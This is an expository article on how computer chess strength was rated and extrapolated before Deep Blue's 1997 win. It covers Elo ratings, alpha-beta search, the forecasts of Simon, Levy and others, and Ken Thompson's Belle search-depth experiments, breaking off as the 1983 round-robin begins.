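# Computer chess rating extrapolations before Deep Blue's 1997 match

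## How chess strength is rated and how a program searches

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1950 how a machine could choose its moves in chess. By the late 1970s the best programs were playing in human tournaments and earning ratings on the same scale as their human opponents. Their ratings rose as computers got faster. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how the rating of Northwestern University's program Chess 4.x climbed steadily as the program moved from one generation of hardware to the next.

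This let people estimate when a program would match the world champion, by adding the rating gain expected from faster hardware to the program's present rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, but experts had disagreed widely about the date. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland (1991) recalls a panel at a 1984 computing conference in San Francisco. Monty Newborn, who organised the main computer tournaments, predicted that a program would beat the champion in five years. The programmers Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt said it would happen around the end of the century, and Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, would say only that it was inevitable. Marsland's own answer was never, or at least not until somebody knew the limits of human skill.

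A forecast of when a program will match the champion's rating uses a simple calculation. If the program is G points below the champion, each doubling of computer speed adds p points, and speed doubles every T years, the program will catch up in (G/p) × T years. G and p are hard to estimate, because G depends on what a rating measures and whose list it comes from, and p depends on how a program turns speed into better moves.

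### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor at Marquette University, devised the rating system that the US Chess Federation (USCF) has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) since 1970. Its central idea is that the difference D between two players' ratings predicts the share of the points that the higher-rated player will score, with a win counting one point and a draw half a point. In the form now standard, the expected score E is

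E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player 100 points stronger than the opponent should score 64%, a player 200 points stronger 76%, and a player 400 points stronger 91%. Turned round, the formula converts a result into a rating gap:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

A 75% score, for instance, corresponds to a gap of 191 points. A 100% score corresponds to no finite gap, so the formula can't estimate the difference when one program beats another in every game. Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Elo's original curve came from the normal distribution and that the USCF later switched to the logistic curve given here. The two curves give similar results for close contests but differ for lopsided ones. A 95% score means a gap of about 470 points on the normal curve and about 510 on the logistic.

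After each event, the federation changes a player's rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. Suppose a 2400 player meets ten opponents also rated 2400 and scores seven points instead of the expected five. The new rating is 2420 if K is 10, FIDE's value for established strong players, and 2464 if K is 32, long the usual USCF value. The player's *performance rating*, the rating at which seven points would have been the expected score, is 2547. A rating therefore lags behind the strength of a player who is improving quickly, as programs on new hardware did. Deep Thought, which Hsu and his co-authors built as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, had a USCF rating of 2552 in 1990. Its performance rating was above 2600 in the games it had played since August 1988, when it reached its full speed.

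An average tournament player is rated about 1500 on this scale, and a strong club player somewhere below 2000. A master is customarily rated at least 2200. FIDE requires 2400 for the title of international master and 2500 for grandmaster. Kasparov, the world champion of the period, was rated about 2800. He was the first player to pass that mark, and he peaked at 2851. Against a 2800 champion, a grandmaster rated 2500 should expect to score 15% of the points and a master rated 2200 about 3%.

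These figures are less exact than they look, particularly for machines. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen games against international masters. If the title minimums, 2500 and 2400, are used as rough ratings for the opponents, the first result implies a rating of 2500 for the machine and the second about 2715. Samples this small can easily produce such a gap. The standard deviation of a performance rating is about 90 points over ten games and still about 57 over twenty-five. The USCF labels a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer, and Regan counts at most a dozen notable games against people for each major version of a machine.

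### Rating pools

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Elo kept an existing convention that put a strong club player near 2000. A rating measures a player's strength only relative to a *rating pool*, the set of players who play and are rated against one another, so the same rating in two pools may represent different strengths.

Rating pools drift because a junior typically enters with a low rating, improves, and takes points from established players whose own strength hasn't changed. Unless the federation adds points back, through bonuses or a higher K for newcomers, ratings across the pool slowly fall. The USCF pool ran from novices to grandmasters and had many improving juniors. FIDE's list in the 1980s, apart from its separate women's list, started at about 2200 and held mostly mature players. The two bodies also used different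 values of K and different remedies for the decline. Their ratings were therefore likely to drift apart, and Regan describes this drift as proven.

This affects G directly, because most of the famous machine ratings are American ones, while the champion's rating was a FIDE figure. Hsu and colleagues put Kasparov's record about 300 points above Deep Thought, or roughly 2900. His FIDE rating never got that high, so they had presumably converted it to the American scale. A forecaster who skipped that conversion would have underestimated the gap. Programs that play only each other form another rating pool. Their matches can measure the gap between two machines quite precisely, but only games against people can show where either machine stands on the human scale.

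### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A chess program cannot play out every possible game to its end, so it searches only to a certain depth. It generates its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. A *ply* is one move by one side, so a search of eight plies covers four moves by each player. Arthur Samuel introduced the term in a 1959 paper on machine learning. The positions form a tree with the current position as its root.

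At the bottom of the tree, an *evaluation function* scores each position, mostly on material. A pawn is usually worth 100, a knight or bishop 300 to 350, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. Smaller terms include king safety, pawn structure and how freely the pieces can move. Deep Thought's function had about 120 adjustable parameters, which its builders tuned against the moves in 900 master games. A program then works the scores back up the tree using *minimax* search. It takes the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, assuming that the opponent will choose well.

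A small example shows the procedure and its main shortcut. White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the search stops after two plies. The scores are in pawns, from White's side, and the program examines the replies from left to right.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +2 | skipped | skipped | at most +2 |
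| C | +6 | +1 | skipped | at most +1 |

After move A, Black's best reply leaves White with +3. The first reply to B holds White to +2. Black will never allow more than that, so B can't beat A, and the program drops it without scoring the other two replies. The first reply to C is good for White, but the second rules C out too. The program plays A after scoring six positions, the same move it would have chosen after scoring all nine. This method is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two bounds that the program carries through the tree, one for the score that each side has already secured.

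The order of examination matters a good deal. Had the program tried Black's strong reply to C first, it would have needed only five scores. That is the theoretical minimum. For a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D plies, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that the smallest possible number of end positions is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down respectively. With W = 3 and D = 2 this gives 5, against 9 for plain minimax. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, by Marsland's figure. At eight plies plain minimax would have to score 35⁸ positions, or about 2.3 trillion, and the smallest alpha-beta tree has about 3 million.

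Real programs come close to this minimum by first trying the moves that are likely to be good. They search to one ply, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each round to order the moves in the next. Early experimenters were surprised that this repeated search often took less time than going straight to the full depth. Programs also store the positions they have examined in a large memory table, since different move orders often lead to the same position. They give priority to moves that refuted other moves elsewhere in the tree.

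Alpha-beta is still *full-width* search, or brute force, because it drops a line only after proving that the line can't affect the choice. Some early programmers preferred selective search, in which the program discards moves that merely look unpromising. This saves much more time but can discard the best move. At the 1980 world computer championship, the full-width machine Belle tied with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then won the play-off convincingly. Marsland takes this as perhaps the best evidence up to then that a deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. One play-off is weak evidence, but the field did move towards full-width search.

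### Where the search stops

Stopping a search at a fixed depth can make a program misjudge the final position. Suppose the search ends just after the program has won a knight for a pawn, but the opponent can take a knight back on the next move. The evaluation function counts the extra knight, so the program favours that line. Nearly all programs therefore add a *quiescence search*, which continues past the nominal limit to examine captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet enough to score.

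Even then, a program that is bound to lose its queen can often push the loss past its search limit by making moves that the opponent has to answer. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. Marsland gives a position in which an eight-ply search could give up four pawns in a row this way and still score the queen as safe. One remedy is the *search extension*, which searches selected lines, such as replies to check, more deeply. Deep Thought used a version called singular extensions, which searched further wherever a position had only one good reply, and in one game it announced mate within 19 moves.

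A search depth of "eight plies" describes only the part of the tree that the program covers in full. Two programs with the same nominal depth may search the critical lines to very different lengths, which matters for extrapolation.

### From speed to depth

A faster computer lets the same program search further but doesn't improve its evaluation function. The size of the tree determines how much further it can search.

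Write b for the *effective branching factor*, the number of times more positions a program must search to go one ply deeper. Minimax alone would give a b of about 35. In the smallest alpha-beta tree the number of positions grows roughly as 35^(D/2), so b is the square root of 35, or 5.9. Hsu and colleagues, who count 38 moves in a typical position, give six as well. A search to depth d then visits about c × b^d positions, where c is a constant. A machine that handles s positions per second and has t seconds for its move gets through s × t of them. Setting the two equal and solving for depth gives

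d = log(s × t / c) / log b

Search depth grows with the logarithm of speed, so each doubling of s adds log 2 / log b plies at any depth. With b = 6, that is 0.39 of a ply, and an extra ply takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, doublings. With b = 5, it takes about 2.3. If a ply is worth P rating points (experiments with Belle put P near 200 over much of their range), a doubling of speed should be worth about P/2.6 points when b = 6. Speed and time appear in the formula only as a product, so an experimenter can test how a machine twice as fast would play by giving the present one twice as long to think.

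The derivation assumes that each extra ply multiplies the work by the same factor, b, but in the ideal tree the factor alternates between large and small. By Knuth and Moore's formula, with 35 moves per position, going from eight plies to nine multiplies the number of end positions by 18, while going from nine to ten multiplies it by only 1.9. The figure of 6 is an average over such pairs. The value of b also depends on the search method. Regan credits later methods, which search unpromising moves to a reduced depth, with bringing it below 2. Doubling the speed then adds more than a full ply, though a less thorough one. For the full-width programs of the late 1970s and 1980s, 5 to 6 is a fair figure.

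### The leading machines

Six chess systems recur in the forecasts. Chess 4.x ran on general-purpose computers, and Cray Blitz, by Hyatt and colleagues, ran on Cray supercomputers. Belle, from Bell Laboratories, and Hitech, which Hans Berliner's group built at Carnegie Mellon, both had special hardware for chess. A separate team at Carnegie Mellon built Deep Thought, and three members of that team had joined IBM by 1990 to work on the successor that became Deep Blue.

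Positions per second is a rough way to compare machines, because they differ in how well they order moves and how much work their processors duplicate. Deep Thought had barely more raw speed than its predecessor, ChipTest, but better control made its search about 30% more efficient. The ratings are uneven too. Deep Blue never played enough games to earn an ordinary rating, and its entry is the value that the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted on a chart in 1998. Regan later checked the older ratings by estimating the machines' strength from the quality of their moves instead of their results, and he concludes that the early ratings were basically right. For example, he estimates Belle's rating at the 1983 US Open as 2180, but the margin of error is 300 points either way, so wide that the estimate could hardly have contradicted the earlier rating.

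| Machine | Year | Positions per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.x | 1979 | — | passed 2000 |
| Belle | 1983 | — | passed 2200 (USCF) |
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | 100,000 | above 2200 (provisional, early 1980s) |
| Hitech | 1986–88 | 120,000 | passed 2400 in 1988 |
| Deep Thought | 1988–90 | 750,000 | 2552 (USCF) |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | — | 2700–2750 (Moravec's chart) |

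## Promises and bets that preceded the rating trend

Forecasters predicted when a computer would become chess champion well before any program had a rating. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, made the best-known prediction, which was off by almost thirty years.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, speaking for himself and Newell. The society's journal printed the text early in 1958. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories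 in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

The address was mainly about management. Operations research could handle problems that people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but most executive decisions aren't like that. Simon and Newell thought computers would soon handle those decisions too, because researchers were learning to program *heuristics*, rules of thumb that people use to search for a solution when no efficient procedure exists. They expected the same approach to work for chess.

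Simon and Newell's evidence, which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints at length, was a handful of programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from A. Another, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. A third designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois composed counterpoint. One machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several others were programmed with "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few and that he couldn't set out the detailed evidence there.

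None of this yields a figure of ten years. Simon and Newell appealed to the speed of research but gave no measure of it, for chess or for anything else. They had no value for G, p or T in the calculation (G/p) × T, and could hardly have had one in 1957. In a short history for a book with a preface by Thompson (1990), Marsland dates the first report of a full working chess program to 1958. Before that, researchers had worked through one program's moves by hand and written others that handled only part of the game.

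The ten years ended in November 1967, when the leading program was Mac Hack, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The chess master David Levy, in *The World Computer Championships*, traces the history of programs in tournaments to Mac Hack's appearance in February 1967. Marsland judges it clearly better than every earlier program and better than most casual players. The chess historian Edward Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, reprints one of its wins from a 1968 magazine column by Bobby Fischer, the future world champion. Fischer called Black's play "a disgrace to the human race" but admired the finish, in which Mac Hack gave up its queen to force mate on move 21.

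A program that could beat casual players was still very far from the world title. According to Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, the strongest programs played just above the 1600 level in 1974, while Fischer had retired with a rating of 2780. Under the rating formula, a program almost 1,200 points behind would score about one point in 900 games, though the formula may not hold across so large a gap.

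Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, objected to the predictions straight away. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor*, summarized his complaint as saying the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and replied to each charge in turn. Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect, at least about the date for chess.

### Simon's defence

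In September 1998, sixteen months after Deep Blue's win, the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the prediction had appeared. The exchange is online as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998). Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position, for the same reasons, and joked that "some people never seem to learn".

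It was bold of Simon to claim in 1957 that a machine would ever beat the world chess champion, and some of the world's best players were still denying it thirty years later. He was right, and he lived to see it happen. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he acknowledged that his timing was off by a factor of four, since it took forty years instead of ten.

The problem with "for the same reasons" is that those reasons didn't support a particular date. The existence of a program that played fair checkers, and a few others that played rudimentary chess, was as compatible with a computer champion in forty years as in ten. Anyone who reasons this way again may well be right about what machines will do but wrong by decades about when. The date mattered because without it, nobody could have shown the prediction to be wrong in 1967, or at any time before a machine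 won.

Simon and Newell also expected a different sort of program, one that improved through heuristics, which researchers would find partly by studying how people think. The machines that eventually closed the gap did use heuristics in their evaluation functions and move ordering, but much of their improvement came from examining more positions, so the outcome supports the prediction better than it supports the argument for it.

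### The bet with McCarthy

In August 1968, nine months after Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline had passed, the AI researcher John McCarthy of Stanford University attended a workshop in Edinburgh. At a party there, he lost a friendly game to Levy, then 23 and the reigning Scottish champion, and remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, took half the bet, and McCarthy took the other half.

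Levy was earning £895 a year as a programming assistant in Glasgow, so he had staked more than half his salary. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he explained why he was confident. He had easily beaten a program that Alan Kotok wrote in the early 1960s, a few weeks before the bet, and he thought McCarthy was an expert in AI who didn't realise how difficult chess was.

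Nobody wrote the terms down. Levy would win if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978. Seymour Papert of MIT heard about the bet at a later workshop and offered to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy told Papert that five years would be unfair on him and accepted a £250 bet on ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped write a program called COKO, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his stake to £500, with a side bet that the winning program would be one he had helped to develop. This brought the total to £1,250.

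For most of the ten years Levy had no serious opponent. In the mid-1970s he played twelve programs at once, and Newborn (1977), in *David vs. 12 Goliaths*, recalls expecting him to beat them in time for an early dinner, "most likely before midnight". Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977 because "none of them were good enough", as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him. He changed his mind because Northwestern University's Chess 4.5 did well in tournaments against people.

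Levy met Chess 4.5 at Carnegie Mellon on 1 April 1977. Carnegie-Mellon University's press release, *Chess match* (1977), gave the program's USCF rating as 2070, based on sixteen tournament games, and Levy's rating as 2375. Hans Berliner, who was to provide the commentary, gave the machine one chance in ten. The 305-point gap implies an expected score of about 15% per game for the program. But Levy remembers his international rating in this period as 2360 to 2370 and puts USCF ratings about 150 points higher, so the university had probably compared his FIDE rating with the program's USCF rating. With both ratings on the USCF scale, the gap was about 440 points and the program's expected score was only 7%. Levy won the first game, which made the second unnecessary.

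### Toronto, 1978

The deciding match took place at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in August and September 1978. Levy played in a soundproof booth against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin. It ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 supercomputer in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone. Levy needed only to tie the six-game match to win the bet.

Levy had prepared a method for playing computers. In a column written soon afterwards, he described it as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" (Levy, 1978). Because the program calculated everything within its search depth but nothing beyond it, Levy checked each position for short tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose would become clear only much later. The program had no long-term plan, so sooner or later it would weaken its own position or move a piece away from where it would be needed.

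Levy underestimated a piece sacrifice in the first game, and the program reached an ending three pawns up but could only draw. He won the second and third games with his do-nothing method. Needing only half a point more, he decided to see what would happen if he played to the machine's strength. He chose a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth game, tried to calculate better than the program, and lost. He returned to his usual method in the fifth and won. That made the score 3½–1½, and they didn't play the sixth. Some accounts give 4½–1½, presumably by counting the unplayed game as a win for Levy.

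Estimates of Chess 4.7's strength span about 500 points, more than the distance from a master to a grandmaster. Its 30% score against Levy puts it 147 points below him, or at about 2360 on the American scale if his own rating there was about 2510, as he guessed. Levy thought he could have won by 3½–½ if he had taken no risks in the fourth game, and that score would lower the estimate to about 2170. The slightly older Chess 4.5 had a tournament rating of 2070. In a 1984 article, Levy put the program he had beaten at around 1850. Part of the spread is due to chance, since the standard deviation of a performance rating over five games is well over 100 points. But Levy had also prepared specially for this opponent, which rating formulas don't account for. A master who had never studied how programs lose would probably have found Chess 4.7 harder to beat.

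McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki didn't, according to a letter Levy published in 1979 and reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, so Levy collected £1,000 of his £1,250. McCarthy enclosed a friendly letter with his cheque. As Levy recalled it, McCarthy didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, and he was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force.

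### From Cray Blitz to Deep Thought

In 1979 Dan McCracken, a computer scientist known for his programming textbooks, suggested to Levy that he surely wouldn't make such a bet again. Levy bet him $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match for another five years. The challenger in 1984 was Cray Blitz, the reigning world computer champion. Levy had retired from tournament chess in 1978, so he trained with another international master, Danny Kopec, and they refined the do-nothing strategy. Levy won 4–0, although he thought one game might have been a forfeit after a hardware failure.

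By then Levy could see that the programs were catching up, and he made no more bets of this kind. Instead, he offered $1,000 of his own money, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000, for the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought won the prize in London in December 1989, beating Levy 4–0 as he had predicted. The machine ran in Pittsburgh, and Peter Jansen played its moves on the board. McCarthy's forecast had come true after 21 years instead of ten. Levy said afterwards that Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best.

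Levy's matches settled his bets, but they are a poor record of how fast the programs improved. Chess 4.7 scored 30% against him in 1978, Cray Blitz scored 0% in 1984, and Deep Thought scored 100% in 1989. Cray Blitz was probably stronger than Chess 4.7 despite its lower score, but Levy took it more seriously. By the time he lost every game to Deep Thought, he hadn't played competitively against people for eleven years.

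### The sceptics' dates

Levy won every bet he made about his own games, but his longer forecasts of the 1970s were too pessimistic about machines. In 1973 he wrote that he would clearly win his bet in 1978, and would still win if it were extended by ten years. In the same passage, quoted in Afflictor's blog post *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would gain the International Master title before the turn of the century. He wrote that the idea of an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a ...". His reason was the lack of conceptual progress in more than two decades.

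The ten-year extension was a close call, since it would have expired in August 1988, the month Deep Thought reached its full speed. The forecast about the International Master title was off by about a decade. FIDE doesn't award titles to machines, so no program formally became an International Master. But Deep Thought's 1990 American rating of 2552, less Levy's 150 points, comes to about 2400 on the international scale, the minimum for the title. By then the machine had also beaten Levy, an International Master, four times in a row.

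Levy was right that chess programs had gained few new ideas, but he wrongly assumed that they needed new ideas to improve. Faster computers and many small refinements were enough. He made a similar mistake about endgames. In 1974 he bet programmers at a tournament that within a year they wouldn't be able to make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly, and he won $100 when they didn't even manage to start. Thompson heard Levy's opinion at the same event and worked out that a computer could solve the ending by storing the answer for every position in a table. Levy dismissed the idea. In 1977 he offered a similar bet to Vladimir Arlazarov, who co-wrote the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka. Levy lost about a year later.

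Other sceptics made longer-range forecasts. In 1963 Israel Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote that people would probably hold the championship "for centuries to come". They made an exception for a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain", a description that fits the machines built later. The same year, three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, thought a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. Yuri Averbakh expected that in about 35 years a machine could compete with masters and even grandmasters. David Bronstein guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by then. Averbakh came closest, but his estimate was about ten years too late, since a computer first beat grandmasters in 1988.

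Kasparov was the most categorical. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he told a French magazine in 1989, and asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview. Deep Blue beat him eight years later. All these remarks are in Winter's collection. It also records that in 2004 Smyslov went over his best games with a computer, found many mistakes and conceded that the machine could now outdo anyone.

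Not all strong players were sceptics, though neither Fischer nor Mikhail Botvinnik predicted when a computer would become champion. Fischer told his readers in 1968 that a computer could eventually do it, since it couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon, but he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. Botvinnik, a former world champion, was writing his own chess program. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) quotes him as saying that computers don't get tired as people do, and that "man's program changes very slowly".

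### What the forecasts rested on

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer champion within 10 years | Success of programs in other fields | 39½ years |
| Averbakh | 1963 | Machine competes with grandmasters in about 35 years | Advantages of machines over people | About 25 years |
| McCarthy | 1968 | Program beats Levy within 10 years | Confidence in AI research | 21 years |
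| Levy | 1973 | No program of International Master rank before 2000 | Lack of new ideas | That strength by about 1990 |
| Levy | 1978 | Perhaps a computer champion in 10 to 20 years | His match against Chess 4.7 | 18½ years |
| Kasparov | 1989 | Never | Limits of machine intelligence | 8 years |

Analogies led people to opposite conclusions. Simon and Newell compared chess with proving theorems and playing checkers, which programs could already do to some extent, and concluded that chess would follow soon. Smyslov compared it with composing music and Kasparov with writing novels, and both concluded that it wouldn't follow at all. Such analogies might help someone judge whether a machine could ever play well, but they can't predict when, because they don't include a rate of improvement.

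Forecasts based on confidence in a method were little better. McCarthy, Michie and Papert trusted AI research to produce an intelligent program in five or ten years. In 1973, Levy saw few new ideas in the same research and concluded that programs would stay weak. Both sides assumed that chess strength depended on progress in AI, so neither allowed for how much a familiar kind of program would improve on a faster computer.

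Levy's experience as a player helped him make short-term forecasts. He had played the Kotok program, knew how much weaker it was than he was, and correctly bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. A player can judge a program's current strength from a few games, but not how quickly it is improving, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

By the end of 1978, Levy had reversed the view he published five years earlier. He wrote in his column that Chess 4.7 had been far more difficult for him than he had dreamed possible when he made the bet, and that "within a decade or two" the world champion might well be a program. This is the most accurate forecast in the table, but it deserves limited credit because "a decade or two" is a wide range and "may well" is a cautious phrase. Levy could also misjudge a contest close at hand. Before Kasparov's first match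 with Deep Blue, in 1996, he said that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov lost the first game and won the match 4–2. Still, unlike the earlier forecasts, the 1978 one used two observations of the programs' strength, ten years apart, which gave a crude measure of how fast they were improving.

In his 1984 article, Levy gave ratings for the best programs: just above 1600 in 1974, around 1850 in 1978, and 2203 for Belle in September 1983. The apparently steady gain, about 60 points a year in the first period and 70 in the second, depends on the 1978 figure, which is doubtful. If the 2070 rating of Chess 4.5 in early 1977 is used instead, programs gained about 180 points a year up to then and only about 20 a year afterwards. Levy nonetheless predicted that a program would win a tournament game against a grandmaster within ten years, which happened in four. By 1986 he was drawing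 a trend line through the ratings.

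## Belle's experiments: rating points per extra ply

Ken Thompson measured the effect of search depth alone by having Belle play long series of games against copies of itself that searched to different depths. A trend line through the ratings of the best programs can't separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better programming, because both changed from one leading program to the next. Thompson's results gave forecasters a direct measurement of P, the rating gain from one extra ply, and the first hint that the gain might shrink as programs got stronger.

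### The machine

Thompson's earliest chess program, according to Bell Labs' *Ken, Unix, and Games*, was pure software, and the first Unix manual mentioned it in 1971. He soon began building hardware to help it. The first circuits did little more than generate moves, but he and Joe Condon later added circuits for the evaluation function and parts of the search. The software had examined about 200 positions per second, and the machine they described at a 1981 conference examined about 160,000. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, this 800-fold gain in speed is worth almost four plies.

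Belle's move generator had one circuit for each of the 64 squares, all working at once. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they first found the most valuable enemy piece under attack and then the least valuable piece attacking it. The machine therefore tried the most promising captures first, the order in which alpha-beta pruning works best. A quick count of material and piece placement was often enough to reject a line. If it wasn't, slower circuits assessed pawn structure and mobility. A megabyte of memory stored positions the machine had already examined.

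Belle searched full-width but didn't count a move out of check as a ply, so an "eight-ply" search could go deeper than eight plies in lines with checks. This hardly matters when comparing two copies of Belle, since both followed the same rule, but eight plies in Belle weren't exactly equivalent to eight plies in another program.

### Why Belle played itself

Earlier attempts to relate search to strength compared different programs. Researchers compared the number of positions each program searched in three minutes, roughly the time for one tournament move, with its tournament rating. This meant attributing the whole difference in rating to search, even though a program that searched more positions might also have had a better evaluation function or opening library.

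Two copies of Belle had the same evaluation function and move ordering, so if they searched to the same depth, each should score 50% in the long run. If one searched a ply deeper and scored 75%, the extra ply was the only systematic explanation, and the rating formula converted that score into a rating difference.

Thompson fixed the search depth of each copy of Belle instead of its thinking time, so a slower machine would have played the same moves but taken longer. This separates the effect of depth on playing strength from the effect of speed on depth.

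### One ply against the next

Thompson published his first results in 1982 in a two-page paper, *Computer chess strength*. Each version of Belle played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, starting with three plies against four. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, counts 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, which makes five matches. Monty Newborn's later description would allow a sixth match, eight plies against nine, but that would make 120 games.

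The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, or 20%. By the rating formula,

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.20 / 0.80) = −241

so three plies came out 241 points weaker than four. The four-ply version scored 5½ out of 20 against the five-ply version, or 27.5%, and

D = 400 × log₁₀(0.275 / 0.725) = −168

Heinz gives an average gain of 246 points per ply over the five one-ply steps, which works out to 1,230 points in total. The two lowest steps account for 409 of those points, so the other three must have averaged about 274.

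| Match | Score of the shallower version | Gain from the extra ply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 plies against 4 | 4 out of 20 | 241 |
| 4 plies against 5 | 5½ out of 20 | 168 |
| 5 against 6, 6 against 7, 7 against 8 | about 3½ out of 20 on average | about 274 on average |
| All five matches | — | 246 on average |

The steps from five plies to eight added more rating points, on average, than the two steps below them. This surprised people who expected each further ply to matter less, and it became the best-known result of the experiment. In *CHINOOK*, a 1996 article on their champion checkers program, Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues still cited Thompson's 1982 paper as a sign that strength in chess might rise linearly with depth.

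### How much twenty games can show

These figures depend on very few games. If the three-ply version had won one of the games it lost, its score would have been 5 out of 20 and the gap would have been 191 points instead of 241.

Heinz measures this uncertainty with the usual standard error for a proportion. For a scoring rate w over n games it is

s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

which for an 80% score over 20 games comes to 0.089, or about nine percentage points. The rating formula is steep at lopsided scores, so a small error in the score becomes a large one in the rating. To a good approximation, the standard error of the gap in points is

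174 / √(n × w × (1 − w))

where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. That gives 97 points for the match between three and four plies and 87 for the match between four and five.

A 95% range is more informative than a standard error here because the uncertainty is lopsided. Heinz warns that the simple formula is unreliable when either side scores four points or fewer, as happened in the match between three and four plies. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, puts the deeper version's true scoring rate in that match between 58% and 92%. The fourth ply could therefore have been worth between about 60 and 420 rating points. For the fifth ply, the range is from almost nothing to about 330.

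These ranges are somewhat too wide because the formulas treat every game as a win or a loss, and draws reduce the scatter. If a fifth of the games between the three-ply and four-ply versions were draws, the standard error of the score would fall from 0.089 to 0.074, but the range would still cover hundreds of points.

A 20-game match is better at showing which version is stronger than at showing how much stronger it is. If two equal players never drew, a given player would score 15–5 or better about 2% of the time and 14–6 or better almost 6% of the time. The 16–4 result therefore leaves little doubt that four plies beat three, while the 14½–5½ result for five plies over four is borderline. Nobody seriously doubted that an extra ply helped, but forecasters needed to know how large the gain was and whether it was changing.

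Chance affects the change in gain from one ply to the next more than it affects the gains themselves, because the change is the difference between two uncertain numbers. The measured gain fell from 241 points for the fourth ply to 168 for the fifth, a drop of 73 with a standard error of about 130. Thompson would have needed a change of more than 250 points between neighbouring plies to be confident that it wasn't due to luck alone.

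In the newsgroup discussion *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed much the same ladder without knowing that Thompson had already tried it, and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Heinz replied that it would take about 500 games per match to measure rating differences of 70 points, and about 1,000 for differences of 40 to 50.

Thompson could hardly have played that many games. If Belle needed one minute for an eight-ply search and the branching factor was 5.5, a nine-ply search would take five and a half minutes, and a 60-move game between the two versions would last six and a half hours. A thousand such games would occupy the machine for nine months. Even a 20-game match between nine-ply and ten-ply versions would take about a month. Newborn thought the time required was evidently why Thompson stopped where he did.

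The average gain per ply from three plies to eight is a more precise estimate than the gain from any single added ply. Its standard error is about 44 points, so a ply was probably worth between 160 and 330 points on average over that range. Even 160 points is a substantial gain, but a forecaster who used 330 would expect a program to need about half as many extra plies to catch the champion as a forecaster who used 160.

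### Every depth against every other

Thompson and Condon reported a larger experiment in 1983, in a chapter of the book *Chess Skill in Man and Machine*. Six versions of Belle, searching four to nine plies deep, played a round robin with 20 games between each pair. There were 300 games in all, and each version played 100.

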